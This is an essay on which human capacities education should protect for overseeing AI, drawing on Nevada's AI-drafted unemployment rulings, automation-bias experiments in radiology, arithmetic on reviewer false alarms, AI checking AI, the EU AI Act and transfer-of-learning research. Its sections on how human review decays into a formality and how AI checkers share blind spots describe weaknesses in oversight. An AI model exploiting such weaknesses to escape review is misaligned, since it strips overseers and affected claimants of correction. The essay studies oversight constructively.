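# Which human capacities education should protect when AI does most cognitive work

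## The question, its argument and the terms it needs

As artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over writing, calculation, research and analysis, educators and governments have to decide which of the abilities behind that work people should still learn. Some abilities will keep their value in the job market, and some people will want others for their own sake. The main reason debated here is that people may need certain abilities to oversee AI systems. Someone has to notice the systems' errors, challenge their decisions about people, and make sense of what they do. The evidence comes from the psychology of learning, older disputes about calculators and essays, and recent experiments in which students or workers learn with AI and then have to work without it.

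### A ruling that needs a signature

People who are denied unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal. A state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and writes a decision within 30 days. In early 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment agency was about to hand much of this work to a Google-run AI tool. The tool reviews the hearing record and the documents, checks Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign before it takes effect. Officials estimate that the tool drafts a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes.

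The contract with Google requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. If the tool only just met that standard, about ten of every 100 drafts a referee had to sign would be wrong, with nothing to show which ones. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says his staff have fixed both faults.

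The agency's own account, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), promises referees "complete decision-making authority", and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes them verifying both the software's findings and the relevant law. Critics doubt that this authority will last. In Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services pointed out that the agency saves time only if the review is cursory. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss or override evidence against it. An opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, predicts, without measurements from Nevada, that this bias will turn the referee's signature into a formality, because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck.

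The agency can use the tool without the claimant's consent. She receives a written ruling and must find any mistake in it, and she may get only one good chance to do so. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own. A fact that the tool invented and the referee missed could therefore survive an appeal.

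Britain is trying something more limited. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the country's benefits department is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions.

### How much cognitive work AI does

The phrase "most cognitive work" is a better description of what AI can do, or may soon do, than of what people had handed to it by late 2026. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports that 52% of US workers in Gallup's polling for the second quarter of 2026 used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily, mostly for writing, research and general problem-solving. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a separate national survey in which generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of all US work hours in May.

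AI could help with far more tasks than people use it for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while its usage data showed Claude covering 33%. People also use other companies' models, so the 33% understates total use. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, over a third thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were enthusiasts, and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

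For schools, the forecast matters more than the current share of hours, because a child who starts school in 2026 will leave around 2039. Choosing that child's curriculum means guessing what AI will be doing then.

### The argument in four premises

The case for protecting some human capacities through education has four premises:

1. A society needs people who can oversee AI.
2. Overseeing AI draws on capacities that people build through practice.
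3. AI use removes much of that practice.
4. Schools can supply it.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who thought each was 80% likely and independent of the others should think there is only about a 41% chance that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This calculation is a simplification, because premises can be partly true, and they may hold for medicine but fail for bookkeeping. It still shows why each step sounding reasonable is not enough reason to accept the argument.

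The argument that AI needs human overseers would lose most of its support if automated checks caught AI errors as reliably as people do, or if people made the results worse. Either could be true. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight but notes that overseers miss errors, add biases of their own, and may be unable to keep up in real time with systems of many interacting AI agents. A trial in which removing the human reviewer did not raise the error rate would damage the argument. But accuracy is only part of the reason for having overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, and many would say that a claimant should be able to challenge a ruling however often such rulings are right. No experiment can refute that view, because it concerns what a state owes the people it makes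 decisions about.

Evidence could more easily refute the claim about practice. If novices with a checklist, a well-designed screen and an hour's training caught as many errors as veterans, years of practice would matter little, and so would schooling. Gaube and colleagues list several things an overseer needs other than skill, including access to the right information, enough time, the authority to act and the willingness to use it. If these explain most of the difference between good and bad oversight, the way to improve oversight is to redesign workplaces. A separate literature examines whether a checker must also be able to do the work.

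The argument assumes that using AI takes away practice. Gaube and colleagues describe a central dilemma in which people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. This kind of loss, where an ability someone already had fades through lack of use, is usually called deskilling. The assumption would be wrong if AI removed only drudgery, or if long-term users did as well as anyone else once they no longer had the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that it doesn't support a claim in either direction about whole populations. The experiments that measure learning involve about a thousand people at most, while the datasets with millions of conversations rarely record whether anyone learned anything.

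Surveys do not settle it either. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, yet most reported no change in mental effort. That could mean they are losing practice at writing, or that they are thinking just as hard about something else. In Anthropic's survey, the people who delegated most reported learning at the same rate as everyone else, though the company notes that such self-assessments cannot rule out an erosion of skill. Nevada DETR's use of AI suggests how skill might be lost without anyone noticing. The agency recommends its tool for bringing new staff up to speed, so new referees may learn to judge appeals partly by reading drafts, whereas today's referees learned by deciding appeals themselves.

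That leaves schools to make up the lost practice. They could not do so if what pupils learn there did not carry over to oversight at work, if it faded in the years between, or if the expertise were so specialised that only the job could teach it. The last worry has some merit. Pupils do not learn Nevada unemployment law at 15, and Gaube and colleagues call for investment in training oversight staff, which sounds like a job for employers. But schools might teach the basic skills this expertise depends on, which are reading a document closely, applying a rule to a case and sensing that a figure is wrong.

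Schools are also exposed to the same technology. Fan argues that when earlier machines displaced workers, societies recovered through education, because the next generation moved up to higher-order work that the machines could not do. Pupils can now hand that work to AI too. In 574,740 student conversations that Fan cites, students most often delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). The fourth premise therefore partly depends on the third, because a school can replace lost practice only if its own pupils are still practising.

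### Supervising, contesting and understanding

"Oversight" covers three tasks that should be distinguished because they require different abilities and are often done by different people. Supervising an AI system means watching its work, noticing when it goes wrong, and correcting or stopping it. Contesting means challenging an output or decision with reasons, usually as the person it affects or on that person's behalf. Understanding means knowing why an output is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to predict where the system will fail.

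Gaube and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, as monitoring and intervening by people whom an organisation has assigned to the role. This is close to supervising. It excludes the claimant, who has no assigned role but often has the strongest reason to look for the mistake.

A person can do one of these tasks well and be unable to do the others. For example, a referee might open a draft that orders a claimant to repay $40,000 for eight weeks of benefits. She can see at once that the amount is absurd and send the draft back without knowing whether the tool misplaced a decimal point or mixed up two files. She has supervised successfully with very little understanding, but that may not be enough in the next case, where the same fault produces a sum only $400 too high. Gaube and colleagues deal with this by dividing the labour between front-line staff, who correct single outputs and report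 what they find, and developers, who look for the pattern and repair the system.

People can successfully contest an automated system with even less technical knowledge. South Africa used one to vet applicants for its Social Relief of Distress grant. A think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a civic movement, #PayTheGrants, challenged it in the High Court, which found it unconstitutional and invalid. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the government has appealed, so the ruling may not stand. But the two groups won on constitutional grounds, which a person can argue without being able to build or repair the software.

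The same holds on a smaller scale in Nevada. If a ruling wrongly states that a claimant resigned, she can answer it with her letter of dismissal. To do so, she must read the ruling, find the sentence the decision depends on, and know that she has a right to reply. But she can't tell from her own case whether the system treats one group of claimants worse than another. That pattern shows up only across many cases, and someone with data and statistical training has to look for it.

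An expert can understand a system's risks and still have no power to act on them. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read the contract and security documents for the appeals tool at the request of The Nevada Independent. Son thought the platform was secure but warned that reviewers might trust its drafts too much and that it could still present invented information as fact. As an outside academic, Son can publish that warning but cannot hold back a ruling. Gaube and colleagues argue more generally that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. An organisation that gives its overseers responsibility without control creates an illusion of human control, which better education will not fix.

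A society's oversight capacity is its total ability to supervise, contest and understand AI systems, spread across citizens, professionals and specialists. No one person needs all of it, so the question of which capacities education should protect is also a question of who needs each one.

### Learning, performance and the other basic terms

Most of the evidence about AI and education depends on the difference between performance and learning. Performance is how well someone does during practice, with whatever help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what they can do unaided. A driver who follows a satnav across a city every day for a month performs perfectly but may still get lost without it. Fan notes that people can perform well in practice and learn little, and that practice that goes badly sometimes teaches more than practice that goes smoothly. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues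 that Fan describes, school students with a plain AI tutor did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse on an exam without it.

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool. A shopping list is an example, and hardly anyone minds losing the memory practice. Outsourcing goes further: the person has the AI produce the answer or the text instead of asking it to explain. The same task can be done either way. Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post or article with Claude in its chat and office-work products typically went back and forth with it 13 times. In Claude Code, a product that works more independently, people typically gave a single instruction in a session that produced one. The finished posts may look much alike, but the first group had many more chances to think about what they were writing.

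Transfer is the use of something learned in one context in another. A pupil who has practised adding thirds and quarters and can then add fifths and sixths shows near transfer, because the new task resembles the old one. The same pupil shows far transfer if they later read that a medicine "doubles the risk" of an illness and ask what the risk was to begin with. The claim that schools can prepare people for oversight depends heavily on far transfer, since no teacher can give pupils practice with the AI systems of 2039.

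Studies of learning usually report their results as an effect size, which allows comparison between tests with different scales. The calculation takes the difference between the average scores of two groups and divides it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

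On an exam with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 marks, an effect of 0.27 SD equals 2.7 marks. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 61% of it. Fan reports another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, which found a gain of that size on unaided tests among people who had used an AI assistant. An effect of 0.98 SD would put the middle student ahead of about 84% of the class. Kumar and colleagues found an effect of that size when participants practised empathic communication and the AI judged and guided their attempts.

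Effect sizes and percentages do not convert directly into each other. "17% worse" compares two averages without showing how widely scores vary. A 17% drop is enormous on a test where everyone scores within a few marks of each other, but it may be modest where scores range widely.

### A capacity and the exercise that trains it

Protecting a capacity is different from preserving the exercise schools have traditionally used to teach it. Long division on paper is an exercise, and one capacity it may train is number sense, the feel for size that let the imaginary referee see that $40,000 could not be right. The essay written at home is also an exercise, and the ability to build an argument and find the flaw in someone else's is a capacity. People often defend an exercise by citing the capacity, so it is fair to ask them for evidence that the exercise builds the capacity and that nothing quicker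 would work as well. The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn*, a policy paper on curricula in a future of powerful AI, goes further and raises the possibility that some competencies become obsolete.

Reformers who want to drop the tedious part of an exercise must also show that students will keep the benefit. Research on what psychologists call desirable difficulties, which Fan summarises, suggests that they often won't, because tedious work such as recalling, checking and correcting one's own mistakes is part of how people learn. Nevada faces a similar choice about its referees' old practice of writing every ruling from a blank page, which the state has good reason to end. Referees might still keep the capacity to apply the law to disputed facts if they decided some appeals themselves before seeing the tool's draft. Nobody can say how many appeals that would take without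 testing referees on cases where the tool is switched off.

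## Whether checking AI work requires being able to do it

Nevada's referees are moving from writing rulings to checking them. People can check work they couldn't do themselves if they can test it without the skill that produced it. A homeowner who could never lay a roof, for example, can tell when one leaks. Some of the work AI now does can be tested this way, but much of it can't. If people give up the skills for that work to AI, nobody will be able to supervise it.

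### Work that is easy to check

A child who could never solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a few minutes by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems like this, where a computer can verify a proposed solution quickly, however long it took to find. The child would find it far harder to confirm that the puzzle has no other solution, because no quick inspection of the finished grid can establish that. Checking what is on the page is usually easier than checking that nothing is missing, and some AI errors are omissions, as when Nevada's tool overlooked documents in its trials.

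Good tests do for computer code roughly what the 27 checks do for a sudoku. They run a program on inputs whose right answers are known and report any mismatch, so a person who can't program can read the result. Suppose an AI system writes a program that works out how many weeks of benefit a claimant is owed, and the program passes 200 tests. If none of the 200 invented claimants changed jobs mid-year, the tests don't show whether the program is right for people who did. Spotting that gap requires knowing the benefit rules and how people's working lives go, but not how to program.

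Mathematics has the most reliable check. Programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a reader who trusts the checker need not follow the steps. But the checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one somebody wanted. A company might ask for a proof that its sorting program works, using a formal statement that requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in. A person can notice this without being able to write the program or the proof, though they have to think carefully about what "sorted" means.

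Until recently few people had to judge what a formal proof about software guarantees, because such proofs took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided they run a single thread on inputs up to a set size. A buyer who heard only that the library was "formally verified" might assume that it is safe to run with several threads or that it always gives the right answer, but the proof guarantees neither.

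The same thing happened in pure mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) explains that the proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. Two months later the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A proof checker can pass both, but a person needs to know the subject to see that they answer different questions and why mathematicians also wanted the second answer.

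### Work that a checker has to partly redo

A diagnosis has no equivalent of the 27 checks. A biopsy may reveal the truth weeks later, or it may never be known. Until then, the checker has the same scan as the AI system and must read it. Even researchers who study diagnostic errors struggle to establish the right answers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in a blood vessel that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The most reliable examination was available for only one of the 20 patients. For the others, the researchers relied on agreement between two senior specialists.

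Some parts of a policy brief are easier to check than others. Suppose an AI system drafts one that recommends free bus travel and cites five studies. Someone with no special training can confirm in an hour that the studies exist and contain the quoted figures. But if a sixth, larger study found no benefit, that person will learn of it only by knowing the field or repeating the search. Deciding whether results from a dense city apply to a rural county takes the same judgement needed to write a good brief.

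*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI output the harder it is to check independently. It adds that explanations from the system do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

Research proposals are even harder to check, because experts disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a Claude model write 135 proposals for research in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before any discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, the others agreed 53% of the time, about what chance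 would produce. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Some of the early disagreement arose because someone had misread the text.

These researchers could do the kind of work they were judging, but their judgments were still inconsistent. Haste may explain part of the inconsistency. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. When *TASTE* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion.

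Judges who agree can also be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests how well AI agents choose between directions partway through a long task, notes that judgements of research ideas often reverse once somebody carries out the ideas. Good writing can mislead a judge too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people in the same fields went on to publish. Experts who did not know which was which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A checker who goes by how well a proposal reads would therefore overrate the AI's work.

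### What a reviewer's flags are worth

Even a fairly good reviewer will be wrong most of the time she objects, if the AI system is good. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 30 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. She catches 18 errors and misses 12. She also flags 5% of the 970 correct outputs, which is 48.5 on average. So:

share of her flags that are right = 18 ÷ (18 + 48.5) ≈ 27%

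If the system improves until only five outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer catches three of them and still raises about 50 false alarms, so only about 6% of her flags are right. The table also includes a less able reviewer, who catches 30% of errors and raises false alarms at the same rate.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
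|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 | 48.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 | about 50 | 6% |
| 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 | 48.5 | 16% |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 | about 50 | 3% |

If Nevada's tool only just met its contract, 100 drafts in every 1,000 would be wrong, and about 57% of the better reviewer's flags would be right. As the tool improves, each of her flags becomes less likely to be right, even though her skill has not changed.

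If five drafts in 1,000 are wrong and she spends 20 minutes on each draft, she reads 24 in an eight-hour day. She flags a sound draft about once a day and catches a wrong one about once every 14 working days, so both she and her manager see that she mostly holds up good work. The easy response is to flag less, which cuts the false alarms but also lowers her catch rate towards the less able reviewer's. She may also start to miss errors she would once have noticed. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The table uses the same catch rate however rare errors are, so it probably overstates how many the reviewer would catch.

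The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than a person does, then ask a person to make sure the machine is working properly. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep close visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Employers can do something about this without changing anyone's education. Airport security agencies, for example, insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray queue so that screeners regularly have something to find.

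The better reviewer would make her flags more reliable by cutting false alarms than by catching more errors. If she caught all 30 errors but still flagged 5% of the correct outputs, the share of her flags that were right would rise from 27% to 38%. If she still missed 40% of the errors but flagged only 1% of the correct outputs, that share would rise to 65%. So for her objections to carry weight, she needs to recognise sound work that merely looks odd, which is hard to do from a checklist of warning signs.

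### How much experience protects a reviewer

The best-known experiment on expertise and automation bias used a simulated AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and sorted each into a standard category according to how suspicious it looked, with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust. For the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

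| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three percentage points of one another, so a hospital looking only at those cases would have had almost no way to tell which radiologists could catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group scored more than twice as high as the least experienced, but still got over half the cases wrong.

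The experiment compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Clinics would also soon stop using a tool that was wrong 12 times in 40. Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study fills part of this gap. Nine radiologists read every scan both with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers were certain that the marked spot was harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. The moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

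The tool also helped the novices, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But they had trouble telling true findings from false ones. With the software, they correctly cleared 66% of the patients who had no aneurysm, compared with 94% for the very experienced readers. The ability to tell true findings from false ones did the most to make the imaginary reviewer's flags credible. Each group had only three readers, though, so one unusual radiologist could account for much of the difference.

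Other experiments had similar results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students followed wrong advice most often, then the least experienced doctors. A breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancerous cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy stayed steady. The advanced trainees had completed a dedicated placement in breast imaging, so resistance to misleading output may not take decades to develop. But even when the AI was right, the early-stage trainees correctly categorized only 44% of the cancers, which suggests many could not yet do the task at all.

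Experience has less effect when a tool fails to flag something it should. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the software failed to mark cancers. The share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their knowledge of what a tumour looks like.

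Expertise can also make a person too ready to reject good advice. Knowing when to trust one's own judgement is a separate skill. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of the gullet for signs of disease. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct first diagnosis to a wrong one, even though the AI's suggestion was correct.

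These experiments support the view that checking a diagnosis draws on the ability to make one. They do not prove it, because senior radiologists are not just better at reading scans than junior ones but have also seen more unusual cases and have more standing to overrule a machine. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study admitted they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they doubted, for fear of legal trouble. A cleaner test would train one group of novices to make diagnoses and another, for the same number of hours, to find errors in AI diagnoses, and then compare how many errors each group caught. If the second group caught more, the case for learning to do the work first would be much weaker.

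### Letting AI check AI

Perhaps an AI could do the checking instead. It can read every output, and boredom doesn't make it less accurate. Suppose it catches 90% of the 30 errors in the worked example and wrongly flags only 1% of the correct outputs. The human reviewer would then read about 37 flagged outputs instead of all 1,000, and 74% of the flags would be right, so she would have good reason to take each one seriously. Three errors would go out without anyone having seen them, far fewer than the 12 she would have missed alone.

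How much a second check adds depends on whether the two checkers miss the same errors. If each independently catches 60% of the 30 errors, both will miss about five (0.4 × 0.4 × 30 = 4.8). If the second checker misses the same errors as the first, 12 remain and the second check adds nothing. AI models that learned from much the same text could well share blind spots, and an organisation that did not test for this would trust the result too much.

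An AI checker is easiest to trust when something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a measured result, can settle the answer. The *TASTE* benchmark has neither, and the models did badly on it. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal in 77% of these clearer cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

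Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test used only 92 pairs, so each score could be off by about ten points in either direction, and the ranking of the models means little. But these are among the strongest models available, and an employer could not safely infer from their results in mathematics that they can judge a research plan. The same caution applies to ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

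Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that some of this gap is permanent. They say that people respond to situations in ways that nobody can write down as rules, and that if anyone could, engineers would probably have built those rules into the machines. This is a weak argument against systems that learn from examples, since nobody wrote down the rules for those either. *The Tasteful Agent* gives a reason to expect progress. It describes a model trained to choose between directions in a task using records of how each choice had turned out, with no human ratings of which was better. With the model's advice, another AI agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

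That method needs outcomes, which may arrive too late or not at all. Nobody will ever learn for certain whether some of Nevada's claimants resigned or were dismissed. In such cases, it may only be possible to test an AI checker by comparing it with careful human judgement, as Baig and colleagues had to do. AI checking could greatly reduce the number of people who review outputs one by one, but some people would still need to judge the work well enough to test the checker. Wood and Rebera also point out that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility for a decision, which would remain true however accurate it became.

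### When oversight is a formality

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the software's maker shift blame to the official who signed off. He would have an agency justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

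The reviewer's arithmetic and the mammography results both support Green's doubts about individual reviewers. If he is right, training every front-line official to catch errors would be a poor use of money. But his remedy also requires skilled people to design a trial of the oversight, and someone outside the agency to read the results and notice, for example, that 12 of the 40 test cases contained errors when one in 200 would be realistic. Green's proposal would shift much of the work from supervising to understanding and contesting, and from many officials to a smaller number of specialists and members of the public.

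European law still relies heavily on individual overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate to the case, understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias by name and says overseers should remain aware of it, although awareness may not remove it. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

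These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include decisions about public benefits, hiring and education. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

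Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires overseers to be able to do the task unaided or to catch a minimum share of errors. The law leaves these organisations to decide what competence means and to find people who have it. For now they can appoint people who learned the work before AI did it. Bainbridge saw the same arrangement in the factories of the early 1980s, where the people watching the automatic controls had once run the plant by hand. She warned that later operators could not be expected to have those skills, and that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

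## What carries over from one subject to another

Pupils can't practise on the AI systems they will oversee as adults, so what they learn at school has to carry over to unfamiliar outputs, whether a benefits ruling, a brain scan or a policy brief. Psychologists have looked for this kind of transfer for more than a century and have found little sign that exercising the mind on one subject builds a general ability, usually called critical thinking or judgement, that works on all the others. They have better evidence that people can learn particular reasoning tools, such as asking what would have happened otherwise, and use them on subjects they never studied.

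### Latin as exercise for the mind

Educators in the 19th century argued that studying Latin and geometry would teach pupils to think logically about everything else, because both subjects required logical thinking. In this theory, known as formal discipline, the mind is rather like a muscle that grows stronger whatever it lifts.

The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the idea in 1901 on a simpler skill, guessing the areas of rectangles. They told people the true area after each guess until their guesses became accurate. When the same people then estimated the areas of other shapes of similar size, they had improved much less, and some hadn't improved at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share some element, such as a habit of correcting for one's tendency to guess too low. The psychologist Daniel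 Willingham recounts in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020) that Thorndike later compared high-school students' test scores in autumn and spring and found that those who had taken Latin gained no more than the rest.

Later research on Latin mostly agrees. *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin* (Haag and Stern, 2003) followed 208 pupils at selective schools in Nuremberg. Those who began with Latin and those who began with English had similar IQs and marks at the start. After four years, pupils who had studied Latin throughout were no better at deductive or inductive reasoning than pupils who had studied it for two years or not at all. They were better at finding grammar mistakes in German and at joining short sentences into complex ones, skills they had practised by translating Latin.

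Habits learned in one subject can also cause mistakes in another. Haag and Stern compared 50 German-speaking university students who took a beginners' course in Spanish. Those who had learned French at school averaged 4.0 grammar errors in the final translation, while those who had learned Latin averaged 5.9. Latin uses mainly word endings to show how words relate, whereas Spanish relies more on word order and small words such as prepositions. The Latin learners more often left out the "have" in phrases like "have had".

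Latin may owe its reputation for training the mind to the pupils who choose it. Hauspie, Duyck and colleagues (2024), in *Is studying latin associated with (Non–)linguistic cognitive transfer?*, tested 1,731 secondary pupils and found that those taking Latin already had higher intelligence scores in their first year. The gap was wider in the second year but smaller in the last, when it should have been largest if Latin raised intelligence. Only vocabulary followed the pattern that transfer would produce. Debating and coding clubs may also attract pupils who are already able, so their members' ability is not by itself proof of what the clubs teach.

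### How far is far?

Adding fifths after practising thirds is plainly near transfer, but people use "far" for many different distances. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, set out nine dimensions to make the comparison more exact. Three concern the content:

- the kind of skill, from a fixed procedure to a general principle
- the kind of improvement measured, such as speed, accuracy or choice of approach
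- the demand on memory, which is lowest when someone tells the learner what to use and highest when the learner has to think of it

The other six concern the context: the subject, the physical setting, the time that has passed, the purpose (such as an exam or a job), whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task (such as writing or handling equipment).

A girl who learns about control groups in a science lesson at 15 might later work for a city council. When she is 28, an AI system there claims in a draft report that a new bus lane reduced accidents. To object that accidents may have fallen everywhere, she has to apply the idea to a new subject, in a new place and for a new purpose, 13 years later and without a reminder. Most experiments on transfer test much smaller changes in context. Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to look for a single measure of how much far transfer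 occurs.

### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known experiments on transfer concern the demand on memory. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Fewer than 10% of students thought of this without help.

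In one experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, supposedly as a test of recall. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. A few minutes later, the students tried the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who received no hint, three (20%) found it, two of them only in part. Those two said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 saw the connection.

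The students without the hint recalled as much of the story as those with it, about 33 of its 43 details, but didn't think of using it. When Gick and Holyoak removed the two irrelevant stories in another experiment, 43% solved the puzzle before any hint and 76% by the end. These groups were small, but Pedone and colleagues (2001) give similar typical rates for Gick and Holyoak's work as a whole: about 10% with no story, about 30% with the story alone, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

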